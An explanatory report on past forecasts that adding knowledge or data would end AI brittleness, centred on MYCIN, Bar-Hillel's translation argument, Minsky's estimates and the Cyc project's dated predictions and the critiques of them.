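# Forecasts that more knowledge or more data would end AI brittleness, and how they fared

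## What is brittleness, and why was it blamed on missing knowledge?

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the tendency of a system that performs well on expected cases to fail badly on cases slightly outside them. A medical program may choose antibiotics as well as a specialist does, yet recommend a fatal treatment for a closely related disease. Since the 1980s researchers have predicted several times, sometimes with a date, that such failures would stop once AI systems held enough knowledge or had learned from enough data. They made this prediction about hand-written stores of facts, then about statistical programs that learn from text and speech, and then about large neural networks. Although these systems have little in common, the reasoning was much the same each time, and it took shape around the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s.

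### Expert systems and their edges

An expert system is a program meant to hold the knowledge of a specialist in one narrow field. Its builders interview the specialist, write down what they hear as if/then rules, run the program, and go back to the specialist whenever an answer is bad. Each correction becomes another rule. The method was cheap for what it delivered: Lenat and Feigenbaum, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), reckoned that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks. (Edward Feigenbaum had helped to build Dendral, one of the earliest such programs. Douglas Lenat was by then running Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand.)

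The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The physician answered its questions in single words or stock phrases. MYCIN carried out a rule's action whenever the rule's pattern matched the facts entered so far, and it finished by recommending a course of antibiotics. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, used MYCIN as the main example in a lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983). McCarthy reported that, within its specialty, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease. But if the physician enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria,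 but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before then.

McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually give no sign of having reached their limits.

Lenat and Feigenbaum described the same fault as a fall from a high plateau of competence straight to the bottom when an expert system reaches the edge of its knowledge. Their example was a hypothetical skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the mid-1980s, Lenat similarly joked that MYCIN, if asked to treat a broken bicycle, would name the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely has. The cholera case is better evidence because cholera is a bacterial infection and MYCIN was a program about bacterial infections, whereas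 a car is far from the cases a skin-disease program is meant for.

People also struggle outside what they know, as Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded, but they can handle a wider range of problems and their performance declines more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with the same company's other products, then on switching the circuit off and on or hitting it. MYCIN had no general knowledge to fall back on when its specialized knowledge ran out.

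### Common sense and jaggedness

The engineer's last resort is common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning that people assume others have and rarely state. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described the knowledge part as whatever an encyclopedia would assume its reader already knew, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. In the 1980s, the natural place for such facts was a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules written in a form a program can reason with. Later systems take in facts by adjusting very many internal numbers to fit their training data, the text or other examples they learn from. Scaling means improving a model of this kind by increasing its size, training data and computation.

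Brittleness is easy to confuse with jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged when it performs at expert level on many challenging tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the expression "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024, and the image behind it to a 2023 paper that Ethan Mollick co-wrote.

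Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail within a task as the cases get stranger, while jaggedness is unevenness in its performance across tasks. A good chess program is about as jagged as a system can be, because it only plays chess, but it still plays well when an opponent makes an odd move. A translation program might be equally good in fifty languages and still fail on slang in all of them. Curing one fault could therefore leave the other unchanged, and anyone who forecasts "general" ability should say which one they expect to disappear.

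### From a failure to a missing fact

The forecasts rest on a short inference. When a system fails, someone investigates and finds a fact it lacked or a kind of example it had never encountered. The forecasters conclude that enough facts or examples will end the failures.

People who built expert systems naturally blamed brittleness on missing knowledge, because adding knowledge worked. Lenat and Feigenbaum's best example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. For one formula, 42,867,912 structures were possible in three-dimensional space. Rules about how atoms bond cut that to 14.7 million, rules of thumb about mass spectra to 1.28 million, and first principles of chemistry to 1.07 million. When the builders added rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, one structure remained.

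Researchers have also drawn the same inference about newer systems that aren't built from if/then rules. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models are strong at some tasks and weak at others because their training data barely captures certain abilities, and it proposes to reduce this unevenness with new data from neuroscience.

But even if a system failed because it lacked a fact, adding enough facts will prevent such failures only under two conditions. The missing facts must run out, or at least become rare, at some number that a project can reach, and the system must use the facts it has when they matter. Dendral could meet both conditions because it did one job in one branch of chemistry, while a system that has to deal with everyday life may meet neither.

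### Bar-Hillel's box

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who worked on machine translation, saw both gaps before Dendral existed. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued against the hope that fully automatic translation could be as good as a human translator's. His example was a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and is very happy to find it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and every competent reader of English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to choose that meaning.

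Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had thought that looking at enough words on either side of such a word would make its meaning unambiguous. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for intelligent readers. The neighbouring words don't contain the answer, so the reader has to supply it from knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. A rule based only on which words are nearby fails when the words change places. If it correctly picks the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", it will wrongly pick the same meaning in "The inkstand was in the pen".

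Bar-Hillel's colleagues first reacted by suggesting that the machine be given the knowledge. He thought this was hopeless. The machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", and the number of facts people know is in a certain sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

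This is a weak argument about storage. People infer that there are fewer than ten chairs, as Bar-Hillel himself went on to say, and a machine could store "eight" and work out the rest. His better point was that nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when an intelligent person would. More storage would not answer that objection, because it is about using knowledge.

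Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like this occur, and he allowed that a whole article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occur, he argued, the output needs a human editor. He also warned against the "80% fallacy", a term he took from earlier writers. People who have removed 80% of the ambiguity in a text tend to think the rest needs only a little more effort. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and he thought a few percent could never be removed.

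Masterman (1959) could reply early because Bar-Hillel (1959) had already circulated the sentence. She observed that Bar-Hillel could clearly construct many more like it, and concluded that researchers should extract their common features and deal with those. A finite method may handle all the hard cases if they share a structure, but if each depends on a different unrelated fact, a translation program would again need an encyclopedia. He and colleagues used the sentence as the title of a 2020 test set of Chinese sentences that need common sense to translate into English. The experiments in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) used a thousand examples from that set, including one whose literal translation has an army eating up an enemy division.

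### How many facts?

Marvin Minsky of MIT thought the amount of knowledge a machine needed was finite and not very large. In his 1968 introduction to the collection *Semantic Information Processing*, he reasoned that a person has fewer than ten areas of knowledge with more than ten thousand "links" each. He estimated that a machine would need on the order of a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He suggested that unconvinced readers multiply the figures by ten.

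Minsky's estimates of the knowledge required grew over time. Minsky (2000), in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, estimated millions of units for language alone (perhaps a thousand common words, each linked to thousands of other concepts), and a similar number each for vision, hearing, handling objects and dealing with people. *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a text from a later book of his, suggests a few dozen million. That is a few hundred times his 1968 figure for sensible behaviour and a few dozen times his figure for great intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1998), a long-standing critic of AI, contrasted the original 100,000 facts in *Why Symbolic AI Failed* with Minsky's view a generation later that AI was the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

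A few dozen million is still a finite number. Lenat and Feigenbaum also used the box and the pen as evidence that a program needs the encyclopedia, but they argued that people could write one. A person has only about 200,000 hours between birth and age 21 to learn anything, and much of what they learn concerns only their own home and family.

Even if the total number of facts is finite, collecting most of them may not be enough, because a single case can depend on many at once. In Minsky's example, "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips," readers infer that Fred is a customer in a restaurant, that he means potato chips and not wood chips, that he wants one portion, and that he expects it within minutes. Suppose that understanding a sentence takes ten such facts, and that a knowledge base holds 90% of all the facts people use. If the gaps fall at random, all ten facts will be present only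 about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). For all ten to be present 90% of the time, the knowledge base has to hold about 99% of the facts. Real gaps are not random, since builders can reduce the problem by entering the most common facts first. But coverage, meaning the share of the cases met in use that a system's knowledge or training data already contains or closely resembles, can stay poor long after the knowledge base looks nearly complete.

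Exceptions make the counting harder. In a story that Dreyfus discussed, Janet decides to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but Penny tells her not to because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite. A program might work this out from the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but that rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a person can have too many marbles.

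Lenat had met the same problem in practice. A diagnosis program contains the rule that if the patient reports a condition, the patient has it. Eventually a patient lies about insanity in the family, so someone adds an exception to the rule, and later another. Lenat concluded that the program needed general knowledge about people and why they lie, so that it could work out the exceptions itself. Dreyfus concluded from the same endless patching that common sense is mostly know-how, learned by dealing with the world, and that building a list of facts was the wrong approach.

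### Facts that a system holds and does not use

McCarthy does not fit neatly into these camps. He blamed brittleness on missing common sense, and Lenat and colleagues quoted the passage near the start of their article. But he said that programs lacked "knowledge and ability", and he thought researchers understood both only very partially. He also didn't think every program needed them. When asked about MYCIN after the lecture, he replied that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was unclear whether the program needed any of its own. The exchange is printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture.

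His example of the difficulty, in the section *Common Sense Knowledge*, is that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise, or to explain a silence. An if/then rule contains the fact only as a step in one procedure, so a program that uses it to explain a noise might be unable to use it to avoid making one.

A larger knowledge base makes it harder to find the relevant facts, which might be three among ten million. Minsky wrote in 2000 that people must learn effective ways to retrieve and apply knowledge as well as the knowledge itself. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had no method for efficient retrieval and proposed to "finesse it for now", because they thought the true problem would become apparent only in a very large knowledge base. They also argued that methods of reasoning are themselves knowledge,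 so a system that handles its facts badly simply needs more knowledge. But if skill in using facts is itself knowledge, no failure can be evidence against the claim that a system needs more of it, and the number of everyday facts is no longer a good guide to how much work the job will take.

Brittleness has taken a new form in language models. *Jagged Intelligence*, a weak source because it is a page of personal notes, repeats Karpathy's example of a model that can restructure a 100,000-line program but advises someone to walk the fifty metres to the car wash to wash their car. The training data is unlikely to have left out the fact that washing a car requires the car. One could check by asking the model directly. If it answers correctly, more documents stating the fact probably wouldn't help, though examples of people using it might.

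### Scoring a forecast

Each of these forecasts makes several claims, and a project can fulfil one without the others. A fair assessment therefore considers four parts separately: the input promised (so many facts, words of text or miles of driving), the mechanism that would turn the input into better performance, the outcome, and the date. Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 forecast stated all four. The input was a knowledge base of under a million frames (each a record of one concept and its properties), which would require about two person-centuries of work and $50 million. The mechanism was generalisation and analogy. The outcome, the least precise part, was a "significant performance increase", and the date was about a decade away.

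The input needs a score of its own, because it is the part that builders control and the part they are most tempted to report as success. A team can enter its million facts on schedule and end up with a program that is no more sensible than before. The outcome then gets one of five verdicts:

- Met: the outcome arrived by the date, through the mechanism named.
- Met late: the mechanism worked, but after the date.
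- Met by another method: the outcome arrived, and something other than the promised mechanism produced it.
- Not met: the date passed and the outcome has not arrived.
- Too vague to score: no observation would settle it.

The label "met by another method" matters most for judging the inference that machines were brittle because they lacked knowledge, since a forecaster can correctly predict how machines would improve but be mistaken about the reason.

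This report judges sceptics' forecasts by the same standard. Bar-Hillel's claim that "no existing or imaginable program" could tell that "pen" meant a playpen has no end date. A single program that did so, by a method that also worked on similar sentences, would refute it. In the same paper he made the much safer claim that the dream of high-quality automatic translation would not come true in the foreseeable future. His score depends a good deal on which claim we use.

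## What did Cyc's founders predict, and on what reasoning?

Before Cyc, Douglas Lenat spent about nine years on learning programs. The first, AM, began with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for building interesting new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both made discoveries that surprised Lenat, but both eventually stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that they had expected computing time to be the limit, but concluded that the programs had started with too little knowledge to keep making discoveries.

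Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, argued more generally that people mostly learn things close to what they already know, so a program that knows little will learn slowly. He saw two solutions. Researchers could work out everything that evolution builds into a newborn, put it into a machine with a body, and raise the machine like a child, including sending it to kindergarten. Or they could "prime the pump" by writing down the tens of millions of things that everybody knows, after which ordinary learning would take over. Cyc, which Lenat started in September 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, was an attempt at the second.

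Nobody had tried this at full scale, and Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed researchers' incentives. They compared the missing knowledge to a mattress in the road that every driver steers around and no one stops to move. A researcher could work around the gap and have a narrow program running in six months, while filling it would take a decade. They also rejected the hope that something more elegant would make the work unnecessary, such as a set of equations for thought, a learning program that could start from scratch, or a neural net that only needed to be big enough. The last of these is the approach that later produced large language models.

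### The breadth hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that an expert system's performance came mostly from specialist knowledge. In their breadth hypothesis, they claimed that when this knowledge doesn't cover an unexpected situation, a problem solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field.

A factory example shows what Lenat and Feigenbaum thought narrow programs were missing. A program that schedules factory work holds just enough information about each milling machine to draw up a timetable. If someone accidentally drilled a hole through a machine's base plate, most people would realise that the machine could still mill large parts but that a small part might fall through the hole. The program can't work this out because it describes the machine at only one level of detail. For the same reason, they argued, nobody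 could get hundreds of expert systems to cooperate just by connecting them. Each system used its own simplified description of the world, and getting them to work together would take something close to the full common sense that their builders had left out.

The claim about analogy is bolder, because it implies that any fact might help with any problem. In their 1985 article on Cyc, Lenat and colleagues compared medicine to warfare. If Cyc had matched bacteria to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons, and had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could propose a medical version of the rule and make most of the substitutions itself. Analogy would help with new problems and also make knowledge easier to enter, since a person would only have to correct a draft.

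A program can easily find similarities, but finding useful ones is hard. The same article gives the example that a jury has twelve members and shops sell doughnuts by the dozen. The authors expected to handle this with more rules about when an analogy is worth pursuing, and they said the real test would be Cyc's performance once it knew enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged in 1987 that they had less evidence for their idea about breadth than for the one about specialist knowledge, and wrote that they would otherwise have called it a principle.

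### Three ways to add a fact

Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages, which they expected to take three decades in total. People would first spend about a decade entering a large, broad knowledge base by hand. When the knowledge base was large enough, the program would spend about another decade acquiring knowledge faster by reading text and absorbing databases. Once it reached the limits of what people know, it would have to make its own discoveries.

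They supported this with a graph that plots how fast a system can add knowledge against how much it already has. It has three curves:

- Hand entry is roughly flat. As the knowledge base grows, people may take longer to find the related concepts, but they are also more likely to find a similar entry that they can copy and edit. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not know which effect would win.
- Learning from language is slow at first, because a program that knows little can't tell what a sentence means. It speeds up as the program learns more.
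- Discovery also speeds up with knowledge, but for a fluent speaker it is slower than being told. It is the only method that still works at the frontier of human knowledge, where there is nobody left to supply the next fact.

The break-even point, which Lenat called the crossover, is the size at which a knowledge base would take less work to expand by reading and learning than by hand entry. If reading keeps getting faster as knowledge accumulates and hand entry doesn't, reading must eventually overtake hand entry. But the argument doesn't establish whether that happens at a million facts or a billion, and if reading stopped improving too early, it would never happen. The forecast of a decade therefore needed separate evidence about how quickly reading improves. In 1987 there was hardly any, because every existing program had so little knowledge that its learning curve looked flat.

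Invented numbers can illustrate the break-even point. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to enter a fact by hand. When the program reads, a person needs 1 minute to check each fact it extracts and another 20 minutes to repair each wrong one. If a share *e* of the extracted facts is wrong, the person spends an average of 1 + 20*e* minutes per fact. Reading therefore takes less of the person's time than manual entry when *e* is below 0.45, or 45%.

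This is an undemanding standard, but it depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions (all numbers invented) | Minutes per correct fact from reading | Reading wins if the share of errors is below |
|---|---|---|
| Hand entry takes 10 minutes, and checkers repair every error | 1 + 20*e* | 45% |
| Checkers spend the 20 minutes removing a wrong fact, and get no correct fact in return | (1 + 20*e*) / (1 − *e*) | 30% |
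| Checkers miss one error in ten, and each missed error costs 300 minutes later | 1 + 48*e* | 19% |
| Checkers repair every error, but hand entry takes only 5 minutes | 1 + 20*e* | 20% |

Missed errors do a lot of harm because the system reasons from the facts in its knowledge base, so one false fact can lead to many false conclusions. The last row shows another problem for the project. Lenat reported in 1989 that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter, since the basic concepts had begun to converge. This helped the builders, but the easier hand entry became, the better the reading program had to be to overtake it. The crossover would come closer only if the growing knowledge base helped the reading program more than it helped the people typing.

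Reaching the crossover would not necessarily bring sudden growth, either. Suppose that hand entry reaches it after ten years at a steady pace, and that reading speed is proportional to the amount of knowledge in the system. At the crossover, reading adds knowledge as fast as hand entry did, a tenth of the total each year. Growth then compounds at that rate, so the knowledge base takes about seven more years to double. A dramatic take-off would require reading speed to grow considerably faster than knowledge.

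### Does everybody know a million things?

The ten-year schedule also depended on how much there was to enter. Lenat and Feigenbaum offered three estimates of the number of frames:

- Cyc's own estimate was 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, or 900,000.
- Electronic Dictionary Research (EDR), a Japanese project, allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Four languages would give 800,000.
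- Marvin Minsky's estimate was four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed, this is 800,000.

They called these estimates independent and were impressed that all three came out near a million. But the estimates count different things (concepts behind articles, words, and memories), so their agreement is weak evidence for any one of them. Each could also easily have come out differently. Twenty-one years contain about 184,000 hours, and someone who forms memories only during sixteen waking hours a day would have about 490,000 memories. The Cyc figure assumes a one-volume desk encyclopedia. Lenat and colleagues noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has nine times as many articles and that its articles are about five times as long. At the same number of frames per paragraph, the *Britannica* would need about 40 million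 frames.

Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting the connections in a brain or the detail in mental images could give much larger estimates. They set these aside because nobody knew how brains store memories or whether mental images are real. Their answer to the uncertainty was to build the knowledge base and see how big it got.

The labour estimates were similarly simple. The 1985 article assumed that one person could enter one paragraph a day. At that rate, the 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years of 200 working days each. The 1987 estimate of two person-centuries allows about 24 minutes for each of a million frames, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

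The target then grew. By 1989 Lenat was writing of tens of millions of items, and in *Cyc: toward programs with common sense*, Lenat and colleagues (1990) aimed for about 100 million axioms (separate statements in a formal language). Some of this growth is a change of unit, since one frame can hold many statements and a million frames with a hundred statements each would reach the new target. But writing 100 million statements in two person-centuries leaves about 14 seconds for each, including the time to think of it. Either the work had become much larger than the 1987 estimate, or the software would have to produce most of the statements itself.

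Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that Cyc could manage with only around 20–50% of common sense. They reasoned that a listener who knows 30% of the concepts has a 30% chance of knowing the one a speaker picks for an analogy, assuming that speakers pick evenly from all of them. They added that a listener who often fails several times in a row is missing too much. At 30% coverage, a listener would fail three times in a row about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which surely counts as often. At 50% coverage, this would happen 12.5% of the time.

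The estimate is even less encouraging for sentences that need several facts at once, like Minsky's about the chips. At 30% coverage, three independent facts would all be present less than 3% of the time. Lenat and Feigenbaum did say that the distribution was probably uneven, but their figure is for whether one analogy will be available, and most of what they wanted Cyc to do was harder than that.

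### The dated forecasts

Cyc's most informative forecast was about its own rate of progress. The team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and entered what the writer had assumed readers already knew. For example, an article on coke, the fuel made from coal, mentions that it is used to extract metal from ore. It omits that the metal must be worth more than the coke or the ore, which readers can infer because nobody would bother extracting it otherwise. Lenat and colleagues planned to treat about 400 very different articles this way. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the remaining 99% by copying and editing existing entries, such as turning the one for pewter into one for Britannia metal, a similar alloy.

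In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Cyc's founders guessed that this number would settle at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles. Someone entering "panthers", for example, could reuse nearly everything already entered for "lions". At that rate, the last 27,000 articles would need about 2,700 new frames.

This is a good forecast because it tests whether the missing facts run out. However, the test uses an encyclopedia, and people may need other common-sense facts to follow a conversation or cook a meal. The team also planned to sample children's stories, newspapers and short fiction, which would have made a better test.

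The table below combines the other forecasts from the 1985 article, the 1987 paper, Lenat's 1989 editorial, and two works that Lenat wrote in 1990 with R. V. Guha, a colleague on Cyc: *Cyc: A Midterm Report* and a book. The book's forecasts appear in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), a critical review by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

| Published | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
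| 1985 | New common-sense frames fall from dozens per article to about 0.1 | After a few thousand articles |
| 1985 | Hired staff enter the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia | 1988–1993 |
| 1987 | A knowledge base of under a million frames brings a significant increase in performance | About a decade |
| 1987 | Learning from language then brings human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | About a decade after hand entry |
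| 1989 | Half a million entries grow tenfold | Mid-1990 |
| 1989 | Entries grow tenfold again, and it becomes cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own | End of 1994 |
| 1990 (book) | Cyc has human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | Early in the next century |
| 1990 (report) | Nobody would buy a machine without common sense | 2015 |

The 1989 forecasts are the easiest to check, since they give a starting figure, two growth factors and two dates. They imply about 5 million entries by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, which would mean adding 10 million a year between those dates. Fifty people, the most that the 1985 plan had allowed for, would each have to make about 100 entries an hour to do this by hand. So even the "hand entry" stage relied on software to draft most of the entries.

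Lenat ended the 1989 piece by joking that the answer to the question in its title might be "September 1, 1994", since Cyc had started in September 1984 and he still expected the crossover ten years after that. Although the exact date was a joke, he had stated the ten-year schedule seriously. He also fully expected other researchers to count him as a learning researcher again in the second half of the 1990s.

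The 2015 forecast is the most ambitious and among the hardest to score. It describes the best of three levels of success that Guha and Lenat outlined for Cyc. Because it is about what buyers will demand, it could fail even if machines with common sense existed but cost too much. It also includes no threshold for how much common sense a machine needs to qualify.

### How confident were they?

Lenat and Feigenbaum listed their claims from most to least strongly believed. They saw overwhelming evidence that specialist knowledge matters and that AI should proceed by experiment, and strong evidence for the breadth hypothesis. They claimed only "a moderate basis" for the three-stage programme, and considered the evidence that anyone could carry it out before 2000 merely suggestive.

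That last date does not fit the rest of the paper. If hand entry and reading each took a decade, starting in 1984, they would end in 2004, before the discovery stage had properly begun. The 1990 book moved human-level knowledge to the early years of the next century, which fits those durations better. According to Copeland, it also gave the project no better than a 50–60% chance of success. Copeland saw little reason to take any such figure seriously, because nobody knew whether a computer working with symbols could be generally intelligent. This seems too harsh, because readers could at least learn from the figure that the project's own leaders thought failure was about as likely as success, which they could not have learned from the schedule alone.

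The 1985 article attached an "if we fail" clause to each milestone. If the team could not represent one article of each of the 400 kinds after a few years, it would need to rethink the entire project. If the number of new common-sense frames per article did not fall, Lenat and colleagues would consider that an interesting finding about common sense and need new tools or a different way to organise the knowledge, perhaps with simulations of the world.

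The test for the most important outcome was weaker. The team planned to connect Cyc to expert systems and language programs and measure whether they improved. If they did not, one possible explanation was that Cyc had not yet passed the "knee of the curve", and the remedy was to wait until it was closer to its final size. That explanation might have been right, but it meant that a disappointing result at any smaller size could be a reason to keep adding knowledge, and the estimate of the final size kept rising.

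Guha and Lenat thought that even complete failure might indicate whether the symbolic approach was flawed, and how. Copeland doubted this, since the project might collapse because the task was too difficult. Nobody would then know whether the theory was wrong or the team had run out of time.

### Smith's objection, and the trouble with gold

Before entering facts about the world, a team must create what AI researchers call an ontology, an account of what kinds of things there are and how they relate. It has to cover time, substances, causes, beliefs and many other subjects that philosophers have argued about for centuries. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, reviewed the Cyc programme in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopaedia* (1991). In a passage that Copeland quotes, Smith complained that Lenat and his colleagues proposed to "accomplish what others spend lives on"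 in a fairly modest time.

Lenat answered that Cyc could leave these questions unsettled as long as it handled the 99% of common cases that come up in everyday life. For time, the team used a simple grammar for describing periods and 50 relations between them. Lenat admitted that Cyc would struggle with "the Cantor set of moments from three to four p.m.", an infinite set of disconnected moments within the hour, but said that most people would too. The team added new machinery when something proved awkward to represent.

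Copeland tested this pragmatism on particular cases. Cyc treated a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all nuggets, rings, gold teeth and so on. If all the gold in the universe vanished except for one person's gold teeth, the substance gold would, by Cyc's definition, be identical to the set of those teeth. Copeland granted that such mistakes would probably make little difference while the knowledge base was small, but predicted that they would disrupt it as it grew. The example alone doesn't show that Lenat's approach would fail, because a program that answers questions about jewellery may never have to handle a case like this.

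A second example is more damaging because the fact that causes the failure is ordinary common sense. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and fires it at Freda's head. Cyc's default assumptions are that loaded guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive. These conflict here, since a loaded gun would kill her. Guha proposed that Cyc should choose the version of events with the fewest changes that have no possible cause in its knowledge base. The knowledge base includes the fact that a shot from a loaded gun can kill, but nothing that could have unloaded the gun, so Cyc correctly concludes that Freda is dead. Copeland pointed out that if someone adds the fact that a gun becomes unloaded when a person removes the bullets, both changes have a known possible cause, and the rule can no longer choose between them.

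Contradictions posed a similar problem. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that holds both a claim and its denial can derive any falsehood. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect a very large knowledge base to be consistent everywhere. They compared it to a landscape of separately supported hills, each consistent within itself, and noted that physics had progressed for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. Copeland replied that the areas were not separate, because Cyc could use conclusions from one in any other. The breadth hypothesis required this sharing, but more sharing also let errors spread further.

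Smith had criticised John McCarthy's logic-based approach along with Cyc, but McCarthy (1990), in *Conciliating approaches to AI*, thought the dispute was less deep than it sounded. He found the two approaches largely compatible with each other and with "situated" AI, which stresses the circumstances in which a system acts. He also noted that Cyc had recently taken in more logic. This offers some reassurance about the direction of the work but doesn't address Smith's complaint about the schedule.

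### Dreyfus's objections

Hubert Dreyfus thought Cyc had more serious problems than its schedule. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he applied to Cyc his view that common sense is know-how, and went through Lenat's published answers one at a time.

Dreyfus took up one of Lenat's examples, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Lenat asked how a program could know whether "it" was the dog or the window, and what would change if the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it." He took this to show how many facts a reader needs. Dreyfus thought that readers imagine themselves in Mary's place, and that they can do so because they have bodies and know what it is like to want something behind glass. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that Cyc would describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail to understand people doing these things, without having to do them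 itself. Dreyfus objected that they never explained how this would work.

In a television programme that set the two men against each other, the case against Dreyfus rested partly on Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings, a body that moved through the world, and long practice in talking with people. He was right that her case does not show that a machine could learn from text alone, but it suggests that a person can acquire common sense without much of the bodily experience one might have thought essential.

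Dreyfus claimed that common sense requires something like a body, and also that no collection of facts and rules will produce it. A program that understood the sentences about Mary without a body or such a collection would refute the first claim but not the second.

Dreyfus used the example of gifts to support the claim about facts and rules. In some societies, someone who receives a gift must give one in return, but giving back an identical object at once is an insult. A knowledge base could include that rule. But Dreyfus argued that members of the culture don't consult a rule, and that a skilled member can invent a new kind of gift that everyone then recognises as exactly right. Since Cyc was supposed to understand stories, it would have to recognise such inventions too. This is a fair test, and Lenat would presumably have accepted it, because analogy was supposed to extend Cyc's knowledge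 to new cases.

Dreyfus did not think it could. Lenat advised that if two things share some unexplained similarities, it is worth looking for more. Dreyfus answered that any two things are similar in indefinitely many ways, so a program needs to know which similarities matter before it starts looking. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle. "Sally is a block of ice" means that Sally is unemotional, but being unemotional is not a property of ice, so it will not appear on any list of features that Sally and ice share. The jury and the doughnuts do share a feature, but it is useless, which raises the same difficulty.

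The last objection concerned search, a problem that Lenat and Feigenbaum had put off until Cyc was very large. Dreyfus contrasted programs, which slow down as they gain facts, with people, who usually find relevant facts more easily the more they know about a subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum calculated that a million entries can form about a trillion pairs, any of which might support an inference. Lenat accepted the point about programs and proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus replied that this would just give the program more facts to search, and might well make the problem worse.

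Dreyfus's reply proves less than he thought. Adding material can make a collection easier to search, as a catalogue does for a library. Lenat's additions might have worked like a catalogue or like more unsorted books, but his system did not yet exist, and neither man had evidence about one of that size.

Lenat said on television that Cyc had a 60% chance of success. Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved the approach impossible, but he thought it highly likely that the dream of building intelligence from symbolic representations would be over by the end of the century.

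## What happened when Cyc's dates fell due?

Lenat had expected Cyc to be learning mostly on its own by the end of 1994. Eleven months later, *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (Lenat, 1995) reported that the project had taken about a person-century. The team had entered about a million common-sense axioms by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts, and the program had inferred and stored millions more. But reading and machine learning had not taken over from hand entry. Lenat wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point" where Cyc would support both, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

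### A million of what?

The 1989 forecast had implied about 50 million entries by then. How far short Cyc fell depends on what counts as an entry, because the team had changed the way it stored knowledge. Cyc began with frames, which cope badly with statements that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and with statements about what one country believes another wants. The team therefore moved to a form of logic, where the unit is the axiom. Cyc had about a fiftieth of the forecast number if a 1989 entry corresponds to an axiom, and about a five-hundredth if it corresponds to a concept.

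Lenat called the exact count "a red herring", with good reason. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. One axiom stating that occupations are mostly separate, plus a thousand simple ones like "Surgeons are doctors", made another million like "Surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. A team could have raised the count with little effort by adding those million anyway. Size is therefore a poor measure of progress, but Lenat had chosen it himself in 1989 and had tied the break-even date to it.

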